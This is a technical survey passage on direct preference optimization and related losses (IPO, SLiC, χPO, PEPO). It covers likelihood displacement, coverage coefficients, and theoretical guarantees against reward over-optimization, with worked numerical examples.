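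### One loss in three versions

DPO belongs to a family of losses that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues write as a single formula:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[g(\beta h)\big], \qquad h = \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here h is the increase in the log odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The methods differ in their choice of the convex function g.

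| Method | g(z) | Where the loss stops falling |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −ln σ(z) | nowhere; it approaches zero as z grows |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | (z − 1)² | at z = 1, and it rises again beyond |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | max(0, 1 − z) | at z = 1, and it stays at zero beyond |

With β at 0.1, reaching z = 1 means that the preferred answer's odds against the rejected one have grown about 22,000-fold.

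The DPO, IPO and SLiC losses depend on the policy only through the ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l). If both probabilities fall by the same factor, the loss doesn't change, as the three-summary example showed for DPO. RRHF's ranking loss has the same problem, since lowering the scores of all the answers to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them, but RRHF also trains directly on the best answer. RAFT avoids the problem because its loss doesn't use these differences.

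### Two examples with an unseen answer

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a single preference pair. Three answers a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the pair's label marks a as better than b. Since a and b start out equally probable, the DPO loss is ln(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β), which doesn't include the probability of c. The loss reaches zero, its lowest possible value, whenever b has no probability and a has some.

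| Policy | a | b | c | DPO loss | Mean true reward | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0 |
| all on a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| half on c | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| nearly all on c | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 2.23 |

The last three policies fit the label equally well at any β, yet two of them are worse than the reference policy. To fix this, Liu and colleagues add an SFT term on a, which leaves the policy that always gives a as the only solution. Switching to IPO's squared loss instead would still leave more than one solution. At β = 1, that loss is lowest when a is about 2.7 times as probable as b, and a policy can meet that condition exactly whether the probability of c is 0.10 or 0.99.

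In the example from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, y₁ is labelled better than y₂ once and worse than y₂ once, and a third answer, y₃, never appears. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the loss is lowest at h = 0, so every policy that gives them equal, nonzero probability is optimal. Both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) qualify. At (0, 0, 1) the ratio is 0/0 and the loss is undefined, but a policy can come arbitrarily close to that point without increasing the loss.

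### Infinitely many solutions

Both examples arise because there are far more unknowns than constraints. We can write the policy as a vector v with one entry, ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y), for each possible answer. Each labelled pair gives a vector q with +1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 elsewhere, so that h = q·v. These vectors are the rows of a matrix Q. The loss depends on v only through Qv, so adding to v any vector u in the null space of Q, meaning Qu = 0, leaves the loss unchanged.

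Q has one row per pair and one column per possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, so the null space is enormous.

Adapting an earlier result, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on unseen answers. Every prompt must have some answer outside the data, which is practically certain, and the null space must contain a nonzero vector that involves only answers in the data. They move the policy along that vector, which lowers the probability of at least one seen answer, and then adjust the probabilities of the unseen answers until the total is one again.

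They use contradictory labels to satisfy the second condition, which they consider harder to meet, but any set of pairs satisfies it, because one can always lower the log-probability of every seen answer to a prompt by the same amount. The contradictory labels instead give the loss a minimum that the policy can reach. When all the labels for a pair agree, the DPO loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so no policy with positive probabilities for both answers minimizes it.

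The proposition shows which policies the loss permits, but training need not end at a bad one. If every answer had its own adjustable logit (a log-probability before normalization), a gradient step on one pair would raise the preferred answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged. The preferred answer's probability would always rise, and in Liu and colleagues' example training would approach the policy that always gives answer a. But language models compute all their probabilities from shared weights, so a step on one pair also changes the probabilities of answers outside the pair.

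Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tried this on a toy problem with a recurrent neural network, an older type of sequence model. Each sequence was three choices among three actions, giving 27 possible sequences. They fine-tuned the network on three of these, then trained it on a single preference between two of the three, with β at 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to unseen sequences, mostly to a few of them, and the pattern was similar at every β. Runs varied a lot, and in one DPO run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. They used a tiny dataset to exaggerate the problem deliberately. The experiment shows drift but doesn't measure any loss of quality, because only the one preference label makes any sequence better than another.

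### When every label looks certain

The comparisons do constrain the ratio within a pair, but under DPO they can push it towards infinity. Azar, Rowland and colleagues trace this to the Bradley-Terry model in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which introduced IPO. If people prefer one answer to another with probability p, the model assigns the two a reward gap of ln(p/(1−p)). When everyone prefers the first answer, the gap is infinite. The best KL-regularized policy then never gives the second answer, whatever β is, because an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite.

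Under the same formula, small increases in a preference probability near 100% correspond to large increases in the reward gap. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the gap, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%.

People rarely agree completely, but a small sample can make them appear to. If 80% of people prefer an answer, a dataset with one label for the pair records either 100% or 0%. Even with three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favour that answer. DPO fits the recorded frequencies. When these are 100% or 0%, β can still slow the drift, but it no longer determines where unlimited training would lead.

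Ordinary RLHF has some protection against this. Its reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit unanimous labels perfectly, but in practice it underfits them, partly because developers regularize it. The KL penalty then only has to offset a finite reward. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by removing the reward model, though early stopping can still help.

IPO replaces the log odds in the objective with the preference probability itself, which can't exceed 1. It maximizes the chance that the policy's answer beats one drawn from the policy that generated the data, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. This leads to a squared loss with a fixed target for h:

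$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The target is half of 1/τ because the loss uses each label twice. The target is 1/τ for the preferred answer's win and 0 for the same comparison with the answers swapped, so the best compromise is halfway between them. The version in the table above is the same loss with β = 2τ, apart from a constant factor.

Suppose there are only two answers, each with a reference probability of 50%, and everyone prefers the first. With unlimited training, the preferred answer would end up with these probabilities:

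| KL weight (τ in IPO, β in DPO) | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 100% |
| 1 | 62% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 100% |

Azar and colleagues confirmed the contrast by training a policy for 18,000 steps on one consistent ranking of three answers. At every KL weight they tried, DPO converged to always giving the top answer, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when the weight was large.

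That experiment used a label for every pair of answers, and the proof that IPO has a single solution also assumes that the data cover every answer the reference policy could produce. When a third answer is missing from the data, IPO again has infinitely many solutions, as the paper's appendix shows. IPO's fixed margin stops the two answers in a pair from moving too far apart, but it leaves their combined probability as free as DPO does.

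### Likelihood displacement

The loss leaves training free to lower the probability of both answers, and the probability of preferred answers often does fall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers while training lowers the preference loss. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

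Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, the number of training examples, the length of answers or the initial SFT. Razin and colleagues therefore ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, asking the model whether it agreed with a statement. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs with different prompts, and the second figure is from the point in training where the probability had fallen most.

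| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of yes |

The catastrophic cases occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. Razin and colleagues got similar results with IPO and with models trained without SFT, so none of the causes proposed earlier is necessary for displacement.

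Their own explanation starts from the model's last layer. The network turns the prompt into a hidden vector, and each vocabulary token's logit is the inner product of that hidden vector and the token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens are similar, what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

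For example, suppose the token vectors are (−1, 0) for No, (−1, −1) for Never and (1, 1) for Yes, where the first coordinate separates denial from agreement and the second stands for everything else. The difference between No and Never is (0, 1), which is zero in the denial coordinate. If training moves the hidden vector three units in that direction without changing the token vectors, the logit of No stays the same, that of Never falls by 3 and that of Yes rises by 3. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.85 for No, 0.05 for Never and 0.10 for Yes, it ends with 0.30, 0.001 and 0.70. The odds of No against Never have grown twentyfold, in the direction of the preference label, but the policy now usually answers Yes.

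For longer answers, the hidden vectors along the way matter too. Let S₊ be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model produces as it reads the preferred answer, and S₋ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) of a pair as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_+, S_- \rangle - \|S_+\|^2$$

and their analysis predicts more displacement when it is higher. The derivation treats hidden vectors as freely trainable and replaces a set of model-dependent coefficients with 1, so it needed an empirical check. They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512. Preferred answers lost more log-probability the higher a group's score was, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. Edit distance, which earlier work had proposed as a measure of similarity, did not predict displacement.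 CHES partly reflects length, however, because hidden vectors tend to point in similar directions and a long rejected answer therefore raises the score.

Razin and colleagues trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests, but displacement made the models refuse less often. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above other answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of its training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Training on a model's own answers therefore isn't enough to prevent this failure. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, did prevent it. Adding an SFT term also stopped the fall, although refusal rates rose less than with filtering.

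Filtering out similar pairs discards any useful information they contain. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose keeping pairs whose answers are about equally likely under the reference policy, but training on them without a DPO-style loss. Their method tries small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update.

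### How much of the fall is expected

Some fall in the probability of preferred answers would occur even if training went perfectly. Averaged over the reference policy's own answers, the implicit reward is a negative KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

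This is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy changes. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers before running DPO. Those answers then resemble the reference policy's own, so their average log-probability should fall during DPO. In the three-summary example from the first section, shifting probability from A to the better summary B lowers this average by 0.19, even though it improves the policy.

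They tested the idea on Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. With SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell while the gap between them widened. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward of the preferred summaries stayed above zero. In later experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, the model's summaries improved at first as the preferred summaries lost probability, then got worse.

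The argument applies to any training that changes the policy, including RLHF, so a falling average is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. But it concerns only the average and doesn't determine which answers gain probability. It also can't explain the displacement that Razin and colleagues found without prior SFT. *From r to Q* itself warns that DPO may lower the probability of all the data in favour of extrapolated answers.

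### What normalization can explain

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty sums π ln(π/π_ref) over only the answers in the data. Over all possible answers, this sum is the reverse KL, which is lowest when the trained policy π equals the reference policy π_ref. For a single answer, however, the term is lowest when the answer's probability is 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference value. The restricted penalty therefore falls as the seen answers' probabilities drop towards that level from their reference values. If some unseen answer has at least as high a reward as every seen one, then in any optimal policy each seen answer has at most 37% of its reference probability.

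This lemma describes the optimum of one objective compatible with the loss, so like the null-space result, it doesn't predict where training will go. Pipano and colleagues use it to design a penalty whose single-answer term is lowest when the answer's probability is unchanged. In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, the effective β for an answer grows as that answer becomes less probable. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. With DPO, 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in every later one, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. GPT-4 preferred the final DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 35% of the time, and the final SquaredPO model's 51% of the time. Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, and the condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement but hasn't been proven sufficient.

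Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, propose a cause that also applies to methods without a reference policy, such as SimPO, which compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers. They argue that the problem comes from the normalizing sum Z(x), which cancels out of both losses, so neither loss keeps it accurate. In their example, A, B and C start with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only label prefers B to A. Training lowers A to 0.1 and B to 0.2 but leaves C unchanged. The scores then add up to 0.6, and normalizing them raises C's probability from 0.3 to 0.5.

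This account needs a qualification, which Im and colleagues partly supply. A language model's probabilities always sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues showed in the original DPO paper that the implicit reward is automatically the version with Z(x) = 1, so training can't actually break the normalization. What the loss lacks is any dependence on the pair's total probability. Im and colleagues add one:

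$$\lambda \left(\ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

In Liu and colleagues' example, this penalty would hold *a* and *b* at a combined probability of 0.9, so the loss would be lowest only when *a* has 0.9 and *c* has 0.1. The penalty constrains training much less when answers are long, because any one pair has a tiny share of the total probability, and fixing that share leaves nearly all the rest free to move. Im and colleagues also replace each probability in the penalty with a per-token average to make training stable, and these averages don't sum to one.

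In their experiments with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty kept the preferred answers' likelihood roughly constant and raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges answers against GPT-4's, from 21.7% to 25.0%. Results for SimPO were mixed. The penalty slightly lowered the win rate on the same Llama model, from 26.7% to 25.5%. On OLMo-7B it raised the win rate from 5.2% to 8.7%, but average scores on general benchmarks ended 4.8 points below the starting model's, compared with 0.7 points below without the penalty. The case for missing normalization as a common cause is therefore stronger for DPO than for SimPO.

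Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens accounted for much of the displacement. Under DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each answer typically lost about 10. A drop of 10 in one token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less probable, even if no other token changes. This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while the preferred answers in the data become far less probable.

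## What statistical theory says about KL and supervised terms

A finite set of preference pairs leaves the quality of most possible answers uncertain. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on previously collected data, has long faced the same problem. Theorists in that field compare methods by how many labelled pairs each needs to guarantee a policy almost as good as some target policy. By this standard, a KL penalty is too weak, and an SFT term is strong enough only under an assumption that neural networks may not satisfy.

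### Coverage

The number of pairs depends on how well the data cover the target policy. When the answers in the data come from the reference policy, a common measure is the coverage coefficient:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as a policy favours answers that are rare in the data. The reverse KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly. In the three-summary example, the two measures compare as follows.

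| Probabilities of A, B and the empty summary | Reverse KL | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 (reference) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.30, 0.69, 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 0.15, 0.345, 0.505 | 1.73 | 26 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 4.6 | 100 |

Suppose the target is the policy that always gives B, the best summary. Under a single-policy guarantee, the number of pairs needed grows with the target's own coefficient, 2.6. Under an all-policy guarantee, it grows with the largest coefficient of any policy that training could return. Here that is 100, for the policy that always gives the empty summary, even though nobody wants that policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) explains that methods that treat their estimated reward as accurate, including DPO, generally have only the all-policy guarantee. Such a method can end up favoring any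 poorly covered answer that happens to get a high estimate, so the data must cover all the answers. A single-policy guarantee also ensures that, with enough data, the trained policy can't be much worse than the reference policy, because the reference policy's coefficient is 1.

### How far a reward model's accuracy carries

Coverage matters because it determines how well a reward model's accuracy transfers from the reference policy's answers to a new policy's. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on an answer, and ε its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products by the sums of squares, which gives

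$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}} \cdot \sqrt{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,|e(y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}}\,\sqrt{\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e(y)^2} \;=\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$$

Only differences in reward matter, so the full proof applies this step to differences between two answers. More labelled data makes ε smaller, and √C_π is the price of moving to a different policy. The chi-squared divergence measures the same thing, because

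$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2 = \frac{C_\pi - 1}{2}$$

If we know only ε, √C_π is the smallest factor that guarantees the inequality, because the two sides are equal when the errors are proportional to π/π_ref. The reward model in the three-summary example has errors of 0, 0 and 4, so ε is 0.4. For the RLHF policy at β = 1, the upper bound on the average error is 0.59, and the actual average error is 0.43. At β = 0.25, where the policy almost always gives the empty summary, the bound and the actual average error are both 3.95.

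The KL divergence can't replace the coverage coefficient in this bound. Suppose the reward model is right about every answer except one, which it overrates by one point, and a policy gives that answer half the time. The policy's average error is then 0.5, however rare the answer was under the reference policy. If the answer's reference probability falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the mistake becomes much harder to detect in the data. The coverage coefficient rises from 2,500 to 250,000, so its square root rises tenfold, which exactly offsets the smaller ε. The KL divergence rises only from 3.9 to 6.2 nats.

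### Pessimism

A method can avoid the all-policy requirement by being pessimistic, marking down answers whose rewards are uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards. An imagined adversary may swap this distribution for a worse one, at a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence between the two. The worst case is an effective reward of −β ln E[exp(−r/β)], which for a normal distribution is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. At β = 1, an answer with a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1 has an effective reward of 0.5, so it ranks below an answer with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, whose effective reward is 0.895.

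This works only if the uncertainty estimates are good, and an ordinary reward model doesn't provide any. Developers can train several reward models and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty, but Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the relative error of the variance estimate is about 71%.

A penalty on the coverage coefficient gives a form of pessimism without estimating the uncertainty of each answer. Suppose a method picks the policy π̂ with the highest value of estimated reward minus (β/2)C_π. For any policy,

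$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}C_\pi + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

because the difference between the two sides is half a square. The penalty therefore covers the possible error in π̂'s estimated reward, apart from the small last term. If J is the mean true reward and π* is any target policy, it follows that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}} + \frac{\beta}{2}C_{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

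The coverage coefficient of π̂ no longer appears, only the target's. This argument simplifies the proof by Huang and colleagues. A large β makes the second term large because the policy moves too little, while a small β makes the third term large because the policy exploits errors in the reward. A KL penalty can't replace the coverage penalty in this argument because it is too small to offset the possible error for policies that favour rare answers.

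### The SFT term as protection against the worst reward

Liu and colleagues reach pessimism by a different route, which ends in an ordinary SFT term. They look for the policy that does best against an adversarial choice of reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] + L(r)\Big\}$$

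Here 𝓡 is the class of reward functions under consideration, π_base is a baseline policy, η is a weight, and L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of r on the labelled pairs. The adversary chooses r from 𝓡 to make π look worse than the baseline. L(r) penalizes it for contradicting the labels, but not for assigning low rewards to answers outside the data. A policy that copies the baseline is safe because its reward and the baseline's cancel whatever r the adversary chooses.

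Searching for the worst reward for every candidate policy would be impractical, so Liu and colleagues simplify the problem in three steps:

1. Exchange the maximum and the minimum, so that the choice of reward comes first and the policy responds to it. This requires a convexity condition on the reward class.
2. For a fixed reward, the best response is the RLHF optimum π_r. Its mean reward minus the KL penalty is β ln Z(x).
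3. Write the reward in terms of π_r, as DPO does. The objective contains β ln Z(x) − r(x,y′), in which the ln Z(x) terms cancel to leave −β ln(π_r(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)).

The result is

$$\min_{\pi}\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\ln \pi(y' \mid x)\big]$$

which is the DPO loss plus an SFT term on the baseline's answers. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred answers in the dataset, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, this is the usual combination of DPO and SFT, and it singles out the good policy in their three-answer example. They point out that changing β in DPO only rescales the update from each pair, whereas the SFT term can change its direction.

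Their theorem limits how far the resulting policy can fall short of a target π. With N pairs and probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in mean true reward is, up to constant factors, at most

$$\frac{(1+e^{R})^2\,(K^2+1)\,\sqrt{\ln(M/\delta)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sqrt{N}}$$

R is the range of the reward, and M is the size of the reward class, counted to a fine resolution. K is the largest ratio, over reward functions in the class, of the average error on the target's answers to the root-mean-square error on the data. If the data and the baseline both come from the reference policy, K² is at most C_π by the Cauchy-Schwarz step above. So this is a single-policy guarantee.

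The theorem assumes that people label pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model, that their true reward belongs to the class, and that the data cover both the target and the baseline. The SFT version also needs the convexity condition from step 1. The proof sets η and β in proportion to 1/√N, so the weight of the SFT term shrinks as 1/N. With more labels, the policy needs less protection against an adversarial reward.

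### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues build the stronger penalty into DPO itself. Their method, χPO, starts from an RLHF objective that penalizes β times the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The relation between the best policy and the reward then becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) + \text{a term that depends only on } x, \qquad \phi(z) = z + \ln z$$

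The link function φ is the derivative of the penalty, and under a KL penalty alone it would be ln z. Putting the relation between policy and reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss with each ln z replaced by z + ln z. Huang and colleagues also clip the margin between the two answers to the range from −2R to 2R. They keep the KL part because the best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty may give some answers zero probability, and the relation does not hold there. In the theory, any positive weight on the KL part is enough.

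The new link penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to exp(R/β) times as probable as it was under the reference policy. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11, up to constants. An answer with a reference probability of one in 10,000 could reach about 69% under the KL penalty, but at most about one in 900 under the combined penalty.

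The χPO loss also depends on more than the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The first section compared two policies with the same DPO loss of 0.25. The bad one halves the probabilities of A and B and gives the empty summary half the time. At β = 1 and without clipping, its χPO loss is 0.14, compared with 0.08 for the good policy. But when both probabilities are already far below their reference values, z is negligible next to ln z, and the loss behaves like DPO's.

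The main theorem has the same three terms as the short proof above. With n pairs and probability at least 1 − δ, for every target π*,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \beta\, C_{\pi^*} + \frac{V^2 e^{4R}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}$$

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The theorem doesn't require convexity. It does assume that the answers come from the reference policy, that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. It also assumes that no policy in the class has implicit rewards for two answers that differ by more than V. Choosing the best β requires knowing the target's coverage coefficient. Without that knowledge, the shortfall grows with C rather than √C.

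*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also finds that KL regularization is worse than chi-squared regularization in the worst case, but the difference is small if no policy in the policy class is far from the reference policy.

KL also does better when success is measured by a goal that includes the KL penalty. The number of samples needed can then grow in inverse proportion to the permitted shortfall rather than to its square. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), earlier analyses of the reverse KL without pessimism reach this rate only with all-policy coverage or with an extra factor exponential in 1/β. With pessimism, single-policy coverage is enough and the exponential factor disappears. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*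 (2026) describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient for this version of the problem. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves the faster rate without pessimism for a variant of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but only for problems small enough to list every state and action.

### A counterexample with two reward functions

Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO plus an SFT term has no single-policy guarantee in general. Their counterexample has two equally common prompts, four possible answers and a class of just two reward functions, r₁ and r₂. The true reward is r₁. On the main prompt, with n labelled pairs in the data, the set-up is this:

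| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 1/2 | 1/(2n) | 1/(2n) | the rest |
| r₁ (true) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When n is large, about 14% of datasets contain neither a₁ nor a₂. In those datasets, r₁ and r₂ fit the labels equally well. The SFT term doesn't favor either one, because the best policies for r₁ and r₂ differ only by swapping a₁ and a₂, which are equally probable under the reference policy. DPO plus SFT may therefore return the policy for r₂. At n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the formulas give these results on the main prompt.

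| Policy | Probability of a₀ | Probability of a₂ | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| DPO, with or without SFT, for r₂ | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| χPO for r₂ | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

A policy that always gives a₀ would earn 0.5. Its coverage coefficient is only 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should earn close to 0.5 as well. χPO does, even though it has the wrong reward function. Under DPO, a₀ loses most of its probability despite being the best answer in the data, so extrapolation to unseen answers is another possible cause of likelihood displacement.

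A larger β prevents this failure. At β = 0.2, the DPO policy earns 0.46 on this prompt. Huang and colleagues include the other prompt to show that a large β can also do harm. On that prompt, both reward functions give a₀ a small reward and every other answer zero, and a heavily penalized policy moves too little towards a₀. The loss they prove for this case is only about 0.04/ln n, or 0.006 for 1,000 pairs, but it is a problem because it shrinks very slowly. Halving it requires squaring the number of pairs.

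The two theorems don't contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues assume convexity and the counterexample violates it. Their condition holds, for instance, if the average of any two reward functions in the class also belongs to the class. The average of r₁ and r₂ gives a₀, a₁ and a₂ a reward of 0.5 each. If the class contained all such averages, the SFT term would favour this average, and at β = 0.05 the resulting policy would choose a₀ 99.8% of the time.

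With only r₁ and r₂ available, the order of the maximum and minimum matters. If the policy is chosen first, it has to hedge between the two rewards, and its mean reward minus the KL penalty is 0.47 on the main prompt. If the reward is chosen first, the policy can exploit it and reach 0.62. Liu and colleagues' original adversarial method therefore succeeds here, and the failure comes from swapping the maximum and minimum to turn the method into an SFT term.

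Neural networks of a fixed size don't generally form a convex class, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually takes a larger network. But a large network may closely approximate the average, and gradient descent won't necessarily break ties in the worst possible way. So the counterexample rules out a general guarantee for DPO plus SFT but doesn't show how often the combination fails in practice.

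### When the answers come from another model

χPO's guarantee requires the answers in the data to come from the reference policy, and the guarantee for DPO plus SFT requires a known baseline that the data cover. Real datasets often violate both conditions. The answers in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities developers can't inspect.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem for χPO in a simulation with three answers. The best answer made up 93% of the data, but the reference policy gave it a probability of 0.00025. χPO treated the answer as uncertain and chose a worse one.

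Their own method, PEPO, estimates uncertainty from disagreement between policies. It splits the pairs into L separate parts and trains a policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. The final policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of the L policies gives it, after a correction for each policy and prompt.

Suppose one policy gives the three summaries probabilities of 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.15, 0.345 and 0.505. If we ignore the correction, the lower probabilities for each summary are 0.15, 0.345 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02, so the empty summary, the third one, becomes rare even though the second policy produces it about half the time.

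Nobody can add up these minima over all possible answers, but PEPO can sample without the sum. It draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that answer, divided by the probability the first policy gives it. In this example it would accept about half the draws. Sampling takes longer on prompts where the policies disagree strongly. For their large experiments, Barla and colleagues use a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token.

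Their theorem gives a single-policy guarantee, with coverage measured against the unknown policy that produced the data. It doesn't require knowing that policy or the target's coverage coefficient, but it applies only to the tabular setting, where the method learns about each prompt and answer separately. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can have such a guarantee for general policy classes when the policy that produced the data is unknown.

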